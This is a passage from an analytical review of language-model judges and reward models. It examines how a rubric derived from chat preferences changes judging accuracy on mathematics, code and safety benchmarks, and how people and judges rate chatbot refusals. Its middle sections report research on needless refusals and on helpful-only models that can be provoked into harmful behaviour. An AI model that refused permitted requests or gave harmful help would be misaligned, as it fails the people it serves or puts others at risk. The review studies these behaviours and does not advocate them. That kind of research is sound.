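The rubric's main advantage is that it improved all six judges, which no other guidance in the table did. Its average gain was 3.5 points, compared with 1.6 for the Arena-Hard prompt and 0.6 for Inverse Constitutional AI. However, it was not the best guidance for every judge. Qwen3-8B judged 9 more pairs correctly with the rubric, but 19 more with the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first.

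Qwen3-32B gains twice as much on JudgeBench as on RM-Bench, although a preference for style has less opportunity to affect the results on JudgeBench. This is evidence that style does not fully explain the gains.

These results are limited evidence about mathematics and code. Only 98 of the 350 pairs belong to those categories, and Xie and colleagues report no scores by category, so all 18 extra pairs could have come from general knowledge and reasoning.

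Xie and colleagues may also have scored GPT-4o more leniently than the benchmark does. They report 68.3% without a rubric and 68.9% with the Arena-Hard prompt, while Tan and colleagues report 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt. Xie and colleagues may have shown each pair in only one order, which would raise the score for random guessing from 25% to 50%.

Chance is less likely to explain Qwen3-32B's gain of 18 pairs. The gain exceeds two standard errors if the rubric changed fewer than about 80 verdicts, which is plausible for a judge that was already right three times out of four. Xie and colleagues also extracted five rubrics from different samples of preference pairs, and the judge averaged 80.72% with them and 75.68% without a rubric.

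The standard deviation without a rubric was 0.13 points, equivalent to less than half a pair. That is surprisingly small for a judge that samples its words at random, even with five votes per question.

### How far the judge's ability limits the gain

Xie and colleagues gave the HelpSteer3 rubric to Qwen3-8B and to Llama-3.1-8B, an older Meta model of similar size that is a much weaker judge.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: share of errors removed | Qwen3-8B: accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B: share of errors removed |
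|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 76.21 → 79.80 | 15% | 92.93 → 93.50 | 8% |
| RewardBench 2 | 43.80 → 45.36 | 3% | 74.37 → 80.91 | 26% |
| RM-Bench | 55.99 → 58.57 | 6% | 86.90 → 88.28 | 11% |
| JudgeBench | 61.71 → 63.57 | 5% | 73.14 → 75.71 | 10% |

The rubric helped both models on every benchmark, but Llama still scored far below Qwen. On RM-Bench, Llama with the rubric was 28 points behind Qwen without it. Xie and colleagues suggest that explicit rubrics benefit weaker models more, and Llama did gain more points than Qwen on RewardBench and RM-Bench. On RewardBench 2, however, Qwen gained four times as many points as Llama. Qwen also removed a larger share of its errors than Llama did on three of the four benchmarks, as one would expect if a judge needs a certain level of ability to use the criteria.

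A model's ability to judge answers does not quite match its ability to solve the problems. Tan and colleagues compared four models on solving JudgeBench's problems and on judging pairs of answers to them. All four did better at judging in mathematics and better at solving in coding. GPT-4o, for example, solved 59% of the mathematics problems but judged 75% of the pairs correctly. In coding, it solved 74% of the problems but judged only 60% of the pairs correctly.

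Part of the gap in coding comes from the rule that a judge must give the same verdict whichever answer comes first. But that rule applies to mathematics too, so errors in code seem harder to spot than errors in mathematics. This fits the RM-Bench results, where the rubric removed a much smaller share of Qwen3-32B's errors in code than in mathematics.

### What no general criterion can supply

A judge given a general criterion, such as checking calculations, still has to do the calculations correctly. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 as a judge of 48 proofs for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Every proof had a critical error, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Neither giving it a correct solution to compare against nor taking a majority of five verdicts fixed this, even though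 a correct solution is far more specific help than any chat-derived rubric can give. Newer models are much better at mathematics and would probably accept fewer bad proofs.

Criteria written for a single question can include the answer. In one example from *Rubrics on Trial*, the question is which of three numbers is prime, and the judge is given a criterion to look for 29. If the model that writes the criteria can solve the problem, the judge only has to compare answers. A coding problem rarely has a single correct program to compare against, since very different programs can pass every test.

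This may explain why improving question-specific rubrics helps more with mathematics than with code. In *Rubrics on Trial*, repeatedly testing and revising the criteria raised accuracy on RM-Bench by 11.6 points in mathematics and 4.3 in code, compared with criteria a model wrote in a single attempt. On JudgeBench, the gains were 10.0 and 1.4 points. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revised criteria by looking for bad answers that could satisfy them. Their gains over a similar starting point were 8.6 points in mathematics and 2.7 in code on RM-Bench, and 12.8 and 3.4 on JudgeBench.

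Criteria can help more with judging code when the labels reflect human preferences instead of test results. On the pairs that Zhang and colleagues collected, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 46.9% of the code pairs correctly without criteria and 58.7% with criteria it wrote itself. Its accuracy on science and mathematics hardly changed, from 56.0% to 55.6%. A judge can see from the text whether a program is complete and follows the instructions, but a subtle error may appear only when someone runs it.

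In RM-Bench's Python rounding task, a criterion about following requirements can direct the judge to the rule for rounding halves, but it doesn't include how Python's built-in function rounds them. Running the program on 14.5 would reveal the error, but Xie and colleagues' judge only reads the code. Yang, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparing model may misjudge complex code, and they suggest adding results from running the code.

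*Grading the Graders* (2026), a study of how to verify language models' reasoning, reviews systems that write code and concludes that those that get feedback from running it consistently outperform those that don't. It also notes that the quality of the tests limits how well they can select good programs, and that tests written by language models must also be checked. For example, a judge that tried the rounding program only on 14.2 and 14.7 would find nothing wrong.

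## Why refusal judgements may behave differently

A judge of refusals has to decide whether a chatbot should have helped at all, but a rubric learned from ordinary conversation mostly describes good help. Applying such a rubric literally should make a judge better at spotting needless refusals and worse at approving necessary ones, but Qwen3-32B's results on RM-Bench were nearly the opposite.

### Two requests and five dimensions

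RM-Bench's should-refuse prompts include "How to make a bomb?", and its should-respond prompts include "How to kill an enemy in Video Game?" The table shows which answer each dimension of the HelpSteer3 rubric seems to favour.

| Dimension | Bomb question | Video game question |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Weakly the refusal, which makes no technical claims that could be false | The helpful answer, because the refusal mistakes a game for real violence |
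| Adherence to the prompt | The harmful answer, which supplies what the user asked for | The helpful answer |
| Clarity | Unclear: the refusal is brief, but the instructions give usable steps | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Comprehensive coverage | The harmful answer | The helpful answer |
| Narrative fidelity | Neither, as there is no story or character to preserve | The helpful answer, which treats the fictional setting as fictional |

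Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose by 1.96 points on should-refuse prompts and fell by 0.07 points on should-respond prompts. A judge that simply counted dimensions would show the opposite pattern, because two dimensions favour the harmful answer to the bomb question and only one weakly favours the refusal, while four favour the helpful answer to the game question.

The table is an inference from the rubric's wording, because Xie and colleagues give no example of the guided judge's reasoning about a risky request. Their one example from the chat domain shows that the judge can apply a dimension loosely. To compare answers to a request for an Indonesian recipe, it used the dimension about tone, characters and fictional worlds to check for authentic details, such as sweet soy sauce instead of plain soy sauce.

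A judge that flexible could also misread the dimension about following requirements. One of that dimension's checks lists "forbidden content" among the constraints an answer must respect. In context, this means content the user has ruled out, but a judge with safety training might take it to include bomb-making instructions.

### What the judge already prefers

The rubric has no criterion for when to refuse, because filters and annotators had kept unsafe requests out of the source data. Xie and colleagues take the flat should-respond score as a sign that subtle safety cases may need their own criteria, and they name adversarial safety as an area that a chat-derived rubric may not fully cover. But the missing criterion cannot explain why the judge got 50 more should-refuse comparisons right, or why the rubric's emphasis on fulfilling requests did not visibly worsen its judgements there.

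The judge's own training better explains the lack of damage. Without a rubric, Qwen3-32B preferred the refusal in 2,420 of 2,556 should-refuse comparisons. With the rubric, it still preferred refusals, even though the criteria, read literally, tend to favour the harmful answer. Its training probably determined which answers it treated as acceptable before it applied the criteria.

An experiment by Bai and colleagues, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), suggests what can happen without such training. They collected two sets of preferences. For one, people chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For the other, people tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two. They then trained preference models, another name for reward models, to score responses mainly for helpfulness or mainly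 for harmlessness.

Each kind of model did much worse than chance on the quality it had not learned, so a model trained only for helpfulness preferred the more harmful response in most pairs. Bai and colleagues explain that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. They also used the preference models to train chatbots, and found that people could provoke the purely helpful ones into harmful behaviour far more easily than the ones trained on both kinds of preference.

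The HelpSteer3 rubric comes from similar data, in which people rewarded good help and unsafe requests were largely missing. A judge that took its preferences only from this rubric might fail in the same way. But Qwen3-32B was already trained as a general assistant when it read the rubric, and reading a page of criteria does not erase that training. The comparison is indirect, because Bai and colleagues trained their models' weights on the preferences rather than giving a finished assistant written criteria.

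Written principles about harm can help make a model safer. *Constitutional AI* (2022) tried to make assistants trained only to be helpful harmless as well, using feedback from a model that followed written principles. The HelpSteer3 rubric has no principles about harm, so any preference for refusing has to come from the judge.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) offers some evidence that safety preferences spread beyond a chatbot's own replies. When open-weight chat models predicted what a user would say, they favoured harmless tasks over harmful ones. This preference was close to zero in models that had only learned to predict text. It emerged in the later training that turns such a model into an assistant, and it was stronger in larger models. Nguyen did not test judging, but a preference that affects predictions about users could plausibly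 affect verdicts on another model's answers too.

More direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote for one or declare a tie. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same pairs of answers to two language-model judges without any special criteria. Pasch distinguishes ethical refusals, which cite harm or impropriety, from technical refusals, which cite limitations such as having no access to current news.

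| Outcome for ethical refusals | Users (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Llama 3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 8 | 31 | 27 |
| Loss | 51 | 50 | 58 |
| Tie | 41 | 19 | 15 |
| Wins as a share of decided votes | 14 | 38 | 32 |

Users declared far more ties than the judges did, which could distort a comparison of win rates. The last row, calculated from the others, excludes ties, and the gap is still large. Pasch also adjusted for length, similarity to the prompt and whether the opposing answer was a refusal. After these adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and only 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by about 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was more lenient than users only towards ethical refusals.

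Pasch calls this a moderation bias but takes no position on whether the users or the judges are right. Both judges still rejected ethical refusals more often than they chose them, as expected if many of the prompts were harmless. The results show that a judge can treat refusals differently from the people whose preferences a rubric summarises. Neither judge was a Qwen model, so the size of the effect may differ for Qwen3-32B.

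A stronger test would give the HelpSteer3 rubric to a judge without safety training, such as the uncensored Llama model that wrote RM-Bench's harmful answers. If the rubric lowered this judge's should-refuse accuracy but raised its accuracy in mathematics, the result would show that the criteria favour harmful help and that Qwen3-32B's training had overridden them.

### Style, length and chance

Safety training explains why should-refuse accuracy was high, but not why it rose with the rubric. Part of the rise probably came from the rubric weakening the judge's preference for long, formatted answers. Without the rubric, the judge made 136 should-refuse errors, 72 of them in hard comparisons, where the harmful answer has the more elaborate style. The rubric removed a net 31 of those 72 errors and 19 of the other 64.

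The method used above for mathematics and code separates the effect of style from the rest of the change.

| Prompts | Style effect, s (points) | Remaining change, d (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Should-refuse | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Should-respond | +4.1 | −0.1 |

A weaker preference for style could explain the whole pattern on should-respond prompts, but it does not explain a further 2-point gain on should-refuse prompts.

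Brevity might explain some of it. The rubric's clarity dimension asks for concise wording, and refusals tend to be shorter than answers that help. Liu and colleagues do not give separate lengths for refusals, but it is possible to estimate them. In the formatted versions, the correct safety answers average 385 tokens and the wrong ones 438. Refusals are correct for 284 prompts and wrong for 157. If R is the average length of a refusal and H that of an answer that complies, then

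284R + 157H = 441 × 385

157R + 284H = 441 × 438

The estimated average length is about 320 tokens for a refusal and 504 for a compliant answer. The same calculation gives 158 and 197 tokens for the plain detailed versions, and 20 and 34 for the concise ones. It assumes that each kind of answer has the same average length in both sets of prompts, which is uncertain because different models wrote the harmful and the helpful answers. Still, it suggests that refusals are shorter even in "normal" comparisons, where both answers nominally have the same style.

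A judge that came to favour shorter answers would therefore choose refusals more often for both kinds of prompt. It would gain on should-refuse prompts and lose on should-respond prompts. Suppose the rubric also helped the judge tell the two kinds of prompt apart, by g points on each, and made it favour refusals by t points on each:

change on should-refuse prompts = g + t = 1.96

change on should-respond prompts = g − t = −0.07

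This gives g = 0.9 and t = 1.0. Under this simple model, about half of the should-refuse gain comes from choosing refusals more often, regardless of the prompt. The published scores cannot show whether brevity, safety training or something else caused that shift.

A ceiling on the scores explains little of the difference between should-refuse and should-respond prompts. The judge improved only on should-refuse prompts, even though it had less room to improve there, having been wrong 5% of the time compared with 15% on should-respond prompts. A ceiling may have limited gains in the easy and normal should-respond comparisons, where the judge was already right 94% of the time, but it would not explain why accuracy there fell.

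Chance is harder to rule out as an explanation. The should-respond set has only 157 prompts, so the standard error of the change is about 4 points if the nine verdicts on each prompt always agree, and 1.3 points if they are independent. A real gain of 2 points could easily appear as no change. The difference between the two sets of prompts is 2.0 points, which is only 1.4 standard errors even if the verdicts are independent. The figures give good reason to doubt that the rubric caused a large loss on should-refuse prompts, but they do not establish that it helps more with harmful requests than with harmless ones.

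### Why RewardBench 2 shows a larger gain

On RewardBench 2, the same rubric raised the same judge's safety score by 10.34 points, five times the gain on RM-Bench's should-refuse prompts. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because Malik and colleagues set each refusal against three compliant answers instead of one. If the judge's errors on the three were independent,

accuracy with four answers = (accuracy with two answers)³

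| | No rubric (%) | With rubric (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench should-refuse, two answers | 94.7 | 96.6 | +2.0 |
| The same, converted to four answers | 84.9 | 90.3 | +5.4 |
| RewardBench 2 safety, four answers | 77.1 | 87.5 | +10.3 |
| The same, converted to two answers | 91.7 | 95.6 | +3.9 |

On a common scale, the gain on RewardBench 2 is about twice as large, rather than five times as large. The conversion probably overstates the effect of the format, because a judge that wrongly penalizes a refusal may rank it below all three alternatives at once. But the conversion still removes much of the apparent conflict.

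The requests may also differ. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people react to refusals, lists some of the safety categories in CoCoNot, the source of RewardBench 2's safety prompts: offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy violations. The HelpSteer3 rubric includes an instruction to penalise fabrication. If RewardBench 2 includes requests to write false information, that criterion would favour declining them even without a rule about harm. A separate score for each category would show whether the gain is concentrated in the false-information requests.

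A third difference is that a general shift towards refusals raises the safety score on RewardBench 2 but lowers should-respond accuracy on RM-Bench. If this shift explained the whole 3.9-point gain, we would expect a similar fall in should-respond accuracy. That accuracy hardly changed overall, although it fell by 2.1 points outside the hard comparisons. This is some evidence that the rubric also helped the judge recognise harmful requests, but with only 157 prompts, a true fall of 4 points remains possible.

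Both results can therefore be right. The rubric seems to strengthen the judge's preference for refusing harmful requests, but neither benchmark shows that it reduces the judge's mistakes on harmless ones. A developer who saw only the RewardBench 2 score might choose the rubric to improve safety and not notice any needless refusals it encouraged.

### A rubric that mentions ethics

Xie and colleagues' other rubric, from UltraFeedback, would be an informative contrast because its ethics dimension includes a warning against evasive answers when a chatbot can safely help. An evasive refusal to help with a video game should therefore lose, since helping is safe, but the warning gives no reason to penalise a refusal to help with a bomb.

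If the wording of criteria matters for refusals, the UltraFeedback rubric should produce higher should-respond accuracy than the HelpSteer3 rubric without reducing should-refuse accuracy. The two rubrics should give similar results on both measures if the judge's training determines nearly all of its refusal judgements. Xie and colleagues have evidently run the comparison, since they report overall scores for both rubrics, but they publish scores by domain only for HelpSteer3.

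The overall scores cannot show how accuracy on safety changed. With the UltraFeedback rubric, Qwen3-32B got about 74 fewer RM-Bench comparisons right. If all of these were should-respond comparisons, accuracy on that group would have fallen by 5 points, but if they were all in mathematics, accuracy there would have fallen by only 1.6 points. On RewardBench 2, the UltraFeedback rubric scored 1.58 points lower with Qwen3-32B and 1.00 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4. In each case, accuracy on safety could have risen while losses elsewhere hid the gain.

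Even with scores by domain, the contrast would be imperfect because the two rubrics differ in every dimension. A cleaner experiment would add the ethics dimension to the HelpSteer3 rubric and leave the rest unchanged. One could also extract a rubric from data that includes harmful requests. *PReMISE* ran Auto-Rubric's extraction method on four datasets, including HH-RLHF, which grew out of Bai and colleagues' work on helpfulness and harmlessness. Its main results average over the four datasets and do not measure refusals separately, but the same set-up could produce a rubric learned partly from people's choices about harm.

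### Policy as well as quality

Better criteria for quality would not settle every refusal, because refusals also depend on the developer's policy. One of Zheng and colleagues' prompts asks for classic jokes. In one version the user is collecting them for a light-hearted coffee-table book, and in the other the user wants jokes that could be turned against particular groups. The request has the same wording in both versions, and the best list of jokes is also the same. Whether the chatbot should supply that list depends on a rule about how to treat the user's purpose.

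Some evaluations put such a rule in the judge's instructions. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a study of building safety into an earlier stage of a model's training, gives its judge a label, harmful or benign, that determines whether a refusal counts as correct. The instructions also say that a response that opens with a disclaimer and then provides the harmful content counts as an answer, not a refusal.

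Xie and colleagues' judge receives no such label. It must infer from the prompt alone whether the benchmark's makers considered the request harmful, and the HelpSteer3 rubric doesn't help with this. When the judge disagrees with the benchmark, it may have misread the request, or it may have read it correctly and applied a stricter or looser policy. The accuracy score counts both as the same error.

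*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) splits a safety judgement into two steps. A judge first assigns a request a category of harm, if any, and a level of severity. It then looks up whether the policy treats that combination as unsafe. For example, it might class a fictional stabbing as low-severity violence. A writing tool's policy could allow this while a children's app's policy forbade it, so two judges applying different policies could agree on the category and severity and still give opposite verdicts.

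That study tests whether judges respond to information about the request and whether they change their verdicts when the policy changes. Its subtitle refers to the "rigid priors" of evaluators, which fits the suggestion that a judge's training can outweigh its written instructions. A judge can also react to policy edits that don't change the meaning. In a case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a DeepSeek model assessed how a software agent handled a task that raised copyright questions. It called the agent's conduct safe on all three runs under the original policy, and again when the researchers rewrote the policy in the passive voice. When they moved an exception for authorised use to the front, the model reversed its verdict.

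The researchers chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it does not show how often such flips happen. But it suggests another way the HelpSteer3 rubric could have changed safety verdicts. A heading about strict compliance might make a judge harsher in general, even though the text below it is about the user's instructions, not safety rules. A rubric with the same content and a milder heading would test this.

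Choosing a judge partly means choosing a content policy. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems for detecting hate speech, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Perspective API, and found that the verdict on the same content depended heavily on the system. Developers also set different content policies for their chatbots (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025, *User preferences for large language model refusals*), and those policies determine which prompts each model declines. If Qwen3-32B's safety training explains its refusal judgements, a judge from another developer could show a different pattern with the same rubric.

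A judge may approve of a response because the judge shares the safety habits of the model that wrote it. To reduce this risk, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of more than 7 million responses, uses one judge from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. The two judges agreed much better on whether borderline responses were safe than on which of three finer categories they belonged to. RM-Bench compares clear refusals with clear compliance, so its scores are weak evidence of how judges handle the responses on which they disagree most.

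A developer with a definite policy can also write it down. Xie and colleagues cite *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a 2024 paper by Mu and colleagues, as an example of criteria that experts write by hand, and they object that such rubrics scale poorly. The objection is reasonable for everyday conversation, where preferences are plentiful and experts are expensive. It is weaker for refusals, because someone has to decide which requests to refuse, and 70 pairs of ordinary chat answers do not contain that decision.

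### How people rate refusals

People's votes are a poor guide to when a chatbot should refuse, so collecting more preference data, with the risky requests left in, probably wouldn't solve the problem. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena to measure how users respond to refusals. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, while ordinary answers won 36%. When paired directly with an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won only about 4% of the time.

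Pasch identified refusals with a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled responses, which classified 88% of test responses correctly. Its errors are unlikely to account for such a large gap. Answers that raised an ethical concern and then helped anyway won 38% of the time, slightly more than ordinary answers. In one example, the chatbot says it does not encourage gambling, then supplies the betting formula the user wanted. Users seem to object much more to the lack of help than to the warning.

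Voters were more tolerant of refusals when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as a request involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the specific request. A rubric extracted from these votes might therefore partly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But the data would still contain far more votes against refusals than for them, and an extraction method that keeps only the most general criteria could easily omit the exception.

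In a controlled experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 480 people rated 3,840 responses to prompts with a stated benign or malicious purpose. The responses ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance. Participants preferred full compliance even when their assigned purpose was malicious. Their next choice was partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details and never says that it is refusing. It drew less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal.

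The participants were all in the United States and were playing a role, so people with real malicious intentions might respond differently. More importantly, user satisfaction is the wrong measure for responses to harmful requests. Someone who wants to build a bomb will be happiest with working instructions, but providing them is the wrong response to a should-refuse prompt.

Partial compliance may be a sensible compromise for less extreme requests, but Zheng and colleagues found that automated evaluators undervalued it. They tested five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge, and partial compliance often ranked last. Several evaluators preferred a flat refusal when the purpose was malicious, while two reward models ranked full compliance first for openly harmful requests, whatever the purpose. Evaluators with similar roles in training can therefore push chatbots in opposite directions.

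The HelpSteer3 rubric would probably not correct this. Its coverage dimension rewards concrete detail, which partially compliant responses deliberately leave out, and its clarity dimension would penalise vagueness. This is again an inference from the rubric's wording, and RM-Bench cannot test it because its safety pairs contain no intermediate responses.

People's behaviour after a refusal varies more than their stated opinions of it. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations in which the same model refused some risky prompts and answered nearly identical ones. The comparison covers 15 models, some of them in two sets of logs. In seven of the 13 cases with enough data for a precise estimate, refusals made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

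The method assumes that chance decides which of two near-identical prompts is refused, which is plausible because chatbots choose their words partly at random. A further message also doesn't reliably show that the user was satisfied. Only one estimate was well above zero, and it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request.

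General criteria may be more useful for deciding how to refuse than whether to refuse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 recent models. The models complied fully with 17% and partly with another 4%. They justified most refusals by calling the request wrong or harmful, and relatively few by citing their own rules. They often offered a safer alternative but seldom softened the refusal in other ways. Li and colleagues warn that this could make people feel ashamed or provoked in sensitive situations.

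Two refusals of the same request can differ considerably in tone, explanation and practical help. People judge these qualities in ordinary conversation, and the chat-derived dimensions on clarity, coverage and tone apply to them directly. A benchmark that paired a curt or moralising refusal with a considerate one would test whether the criteria transfer to comparing refusals. RM-Bench, however, always pairs a refusal with an answer that complies, so a judge could become much better at recognising a good refusal without raising its score.

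## Whether reward models trained on chat preferences show the same pattern

Xie and colleagues turned HelpSteer3 preferences into a written rubric. Wang and colleagues used the same dataset to train reward models, which store preferences in their weights, and scored each model by domain. Models trained on general conversation judged mathematics as well as those trained on specialist data. Models trained on code preferences were not the best at judging code.

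### One starting model, different preferences

Wang and colleagues built each reward model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, by adding a layer that converts its internal representation of an answer into a score. They then trained each model on one or more parts of the dataset. These parts include STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and a multilingual part that covers 13 languages other than English.

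| Training data | Comparisons, including ties | Chat (%) | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 18,638 | 71.9 | 79.8 | 63.1 | 93.5 |
| STEM only | 4,918 | 70.9 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 94.3 |
| Code only | 8,857 | 67.3 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 89.8 |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 86.2 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 94.1 |
| General, STEM and code | 32,413 | 75.4 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 90.4 |

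The general and STEM models score about the same in mathematics. The general part is almost four times as large, so each STEM comparison may still improve the model more. But general conversation also seems to matter. A model trained on all four parts scored 82.7% in mathematics, compared with 75.8% without the STEM part and 74.1% without the general part.

The STEM and multilingual models both judged code more accurately than the code model did, even though annotators for the general, STEM and multilingual parts of the dataset had to skip tasks that required non-trivial code. Leaving the code part out of the full dataset also raised accuracy on code, from 66.1% to 68.4%.

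These differences in code are small for a domain with 228 prompts, where the standard error of a difference is about 4.4 points under the conservative assumptions used above for the rubric's gains. Under the same assumptions, the 8.4-point gap in mathematics between the general and code models is more than three times its standard error, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it.

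The training runs differed in prompt source as well as subject. General and STEM prompts came from WildChat, while code and multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. Wang and colleagues also chose the learning rate and stopping point separately for each model, and they report no repeated runs.

### What the code annotators rewarded

Wang and colleagues suggest that the code preferences measured something different from the benchmarks. They told annotators to consider whether a program was correct, had enough comments and followed established coding styles, whereas RM-Bench and JudgeBench score only correctness. RM-Bench's code problems also come from a collection whose solutions often lack comments, so a preference for well-commented code helps little there.

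The annotators' written reasons partly support this account. Words about length and detail appear in 38.0% of the reasons for code and 31.3% of those for general conversation. But words about correctness are also more common for code (55.1% against 49.4%), so the annotators still cared whether programs worked.

The code model's accuracy was 94.0% on easy comparisons, the highest of any model, but only 52.2% on hard ones, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Wang and colleagues cite the high accuracy on easy comparisons as a sign that the model had learned about style. However, both figures pool all four domains and count every prompt equally, so mathematics, which has the most prompts, affects them most. Separate results for hard code comparisons would test this explanation better.

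### Length and formatting

In every part of HelpSteer3, the preferred answers were longer on average than the rejected ones. Style generally affected the trained model more in the parts where this difference was larger.

| Training data | Extra length of preferred answers (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual only | 3.6 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| General only | 8.7 | 90.4 | 67.5 | 22.9 |
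| STEM only | 10.6 | 90.6 | 70.1 | 20.5 |
| Code only | 19.4 | 94.0 | 52.2 | 41.8 |

Formatting follows a less consistent pattern. Preferred multilingual answers had 76.5% more bold text than rejected ones, the largest difference of the four, but the model trained on them was the least affected by style. With only four models, the link to length is suggestive at best.

The effect is clearest in Wang and colleagues' comparison of the multilingual model with the English one, which they trained on the general, STEM and code parts together. When both answers were concise, the multilingual model scored 84.7% and the English model 84.6%. When the wrong answer was longer than the correct one, the multilingual model fell to 78.3% and the English model to 59.8%. The multilingual model's higher overall score on RM-Bench therefore does not mean it is better at finding errors.

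A chat model can learn a preference for length from the reward model used to train it. Wang and colleagues trained the same chat model separately with each of the two reward models. Its answers on MT Bench averaged 1,828 characters before this training, 6,920 after training with the English reward model, and 1,830 after training with the multilingual one. When asked for a folk tune in a text-based music notation, the version trained with the English reward model also explained the notation, recommended software and gave tips on composing.

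### Where JudgeBench disagrees

The code model is the weakest of the four on RM-Bench but has the highest overall score on JudgeBench. JudgeBench does not deliberately pair plain correct answers with elaborate wrong ones, so a preference for length should lower scores less there.

| Training data | Knowledge (%) | Reasoning (%) | Mathematics (%) | Coding (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
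| General only | 63.6 | 76.5 | 82.1 | 59.5 | 69.7 |
| STEM only | 63.0 | 75.5 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 68.9 |
| Code only | 74.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 54.8 | 72.0 |
| Multilingual only | 66.2 | 71.4 | 82.1 | 59.5 | 69.4 |

In mathematics, the code model judged 47 of 56 pairs correctly, the general model 46 and the STEM model 42. The general model is therefore strong in mathematics on both benchmarks, but the code model is weak in mathematics only on RM-Bench. Its low score there may be largely due to its tendency to score elaborate answers higher.

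Coding gives the same odd result as before. The code model came last, with 23 of 42 pairs correct, while the STEM model got 28. Five pairs is a small difference, but neither benchmark suggests that the code preferences were especially useful for judging code. The code model's lead on general knowledge, 12 pairs out of 154 over the multilingual model, is harder to explain, and Wang and colleagues do not discuss it.

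### High safety scores without unsafe examples

The general model scored 93.5% on safety, even though filters and annotators had removed unsafe requests from its training data. Under RM-Bench's official weighting, a model needs at least 87% on both should-refuse and should-respond prompts to reach this score, so it could not do so by simply preferring refusals.

The training data may have helped with should-respond prompts. The annotation form had a box for "unwarranted refusal", which counted against an answer's correctness. The guidelines also allowed a top helpfulness rating for an answer that explained why the model could not do what the user asked, but the data contained almost no necessary refusals.

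Most of the ability to recognise harmful requests therefore probably came from Llama's earlier training as an assistant. Adding safety data made little difference. Training the same starting model on Skywork-Preference, which draws partly on a dataset about harmful requests and refusals, gave a safety score of 94.2%.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the starting model and kept the preferences fixed. They trained two generative reward models, which write an analysis before giving a score, on all four parts of HelpSteer3. One started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the other from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a smaller model that NVIDIA had derived from the first and trained further on reasoning.

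| Starting model | Chat (%) | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 66.7 | 70.8 | 61.0 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 |

The reasoning model scored 20.6 points higher than the other model in mathematics and 14 points higher in code, but about the same on safety. This fits the idea that both models already judged refusals similarly, while their accuracy in mathematics and code depended on how well they could reason.

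Reward models do not always score well on safety, however. Liu and colleagues tested four older 13-billion-parameter reward models that shared a base model. Each was trained on 60,000 preference pairs from a different source.

| Training data | Should-refuse (%) | Should-respond (%) | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 89.0 | 65.5 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
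| Nectar (chat answers ranked by GPT-4) | 84.6 | 61.6 | 47.9 | 49.5 |
| Stack Exchange (votes on a question-and-answer site) | 50.1 | 81.1 | 50.1 | 51.9 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 47.3 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 50.0 |

Accuracy on prompts that should be refused varied by more than 40 points, so preference data can strongly affect safety judgements. The Chatbot Arena model mostly followed style. It preferred the refusal in 87.1% of easy comparisons but only 8.3% of hard ones. Even when both answers had the same style, it preferred the refusal 45.5% of the time, as one might expect given that refusals on ethical grounds rarely win Arena votes.

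Removing unsafe requests may therefore have kept the HelpSteer3 models from learning to prefer harmful help. It took away examples of good refusals, but also pairs in which people might have preferred the harmful answer. The models' high scores may also be due to their newer and much larger starting model. That probably also explains why they did far better than chance in mathematics, where all four older models were close to guessing.

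### No score from before training

Wang and colleagues don't report a score for the starting model before it learned any preferences, which would be the reward-model equivalent of the unguided judge. The general model's 79.8% in mathematics could therefore include a large gain from chat preferences, a small one or none.

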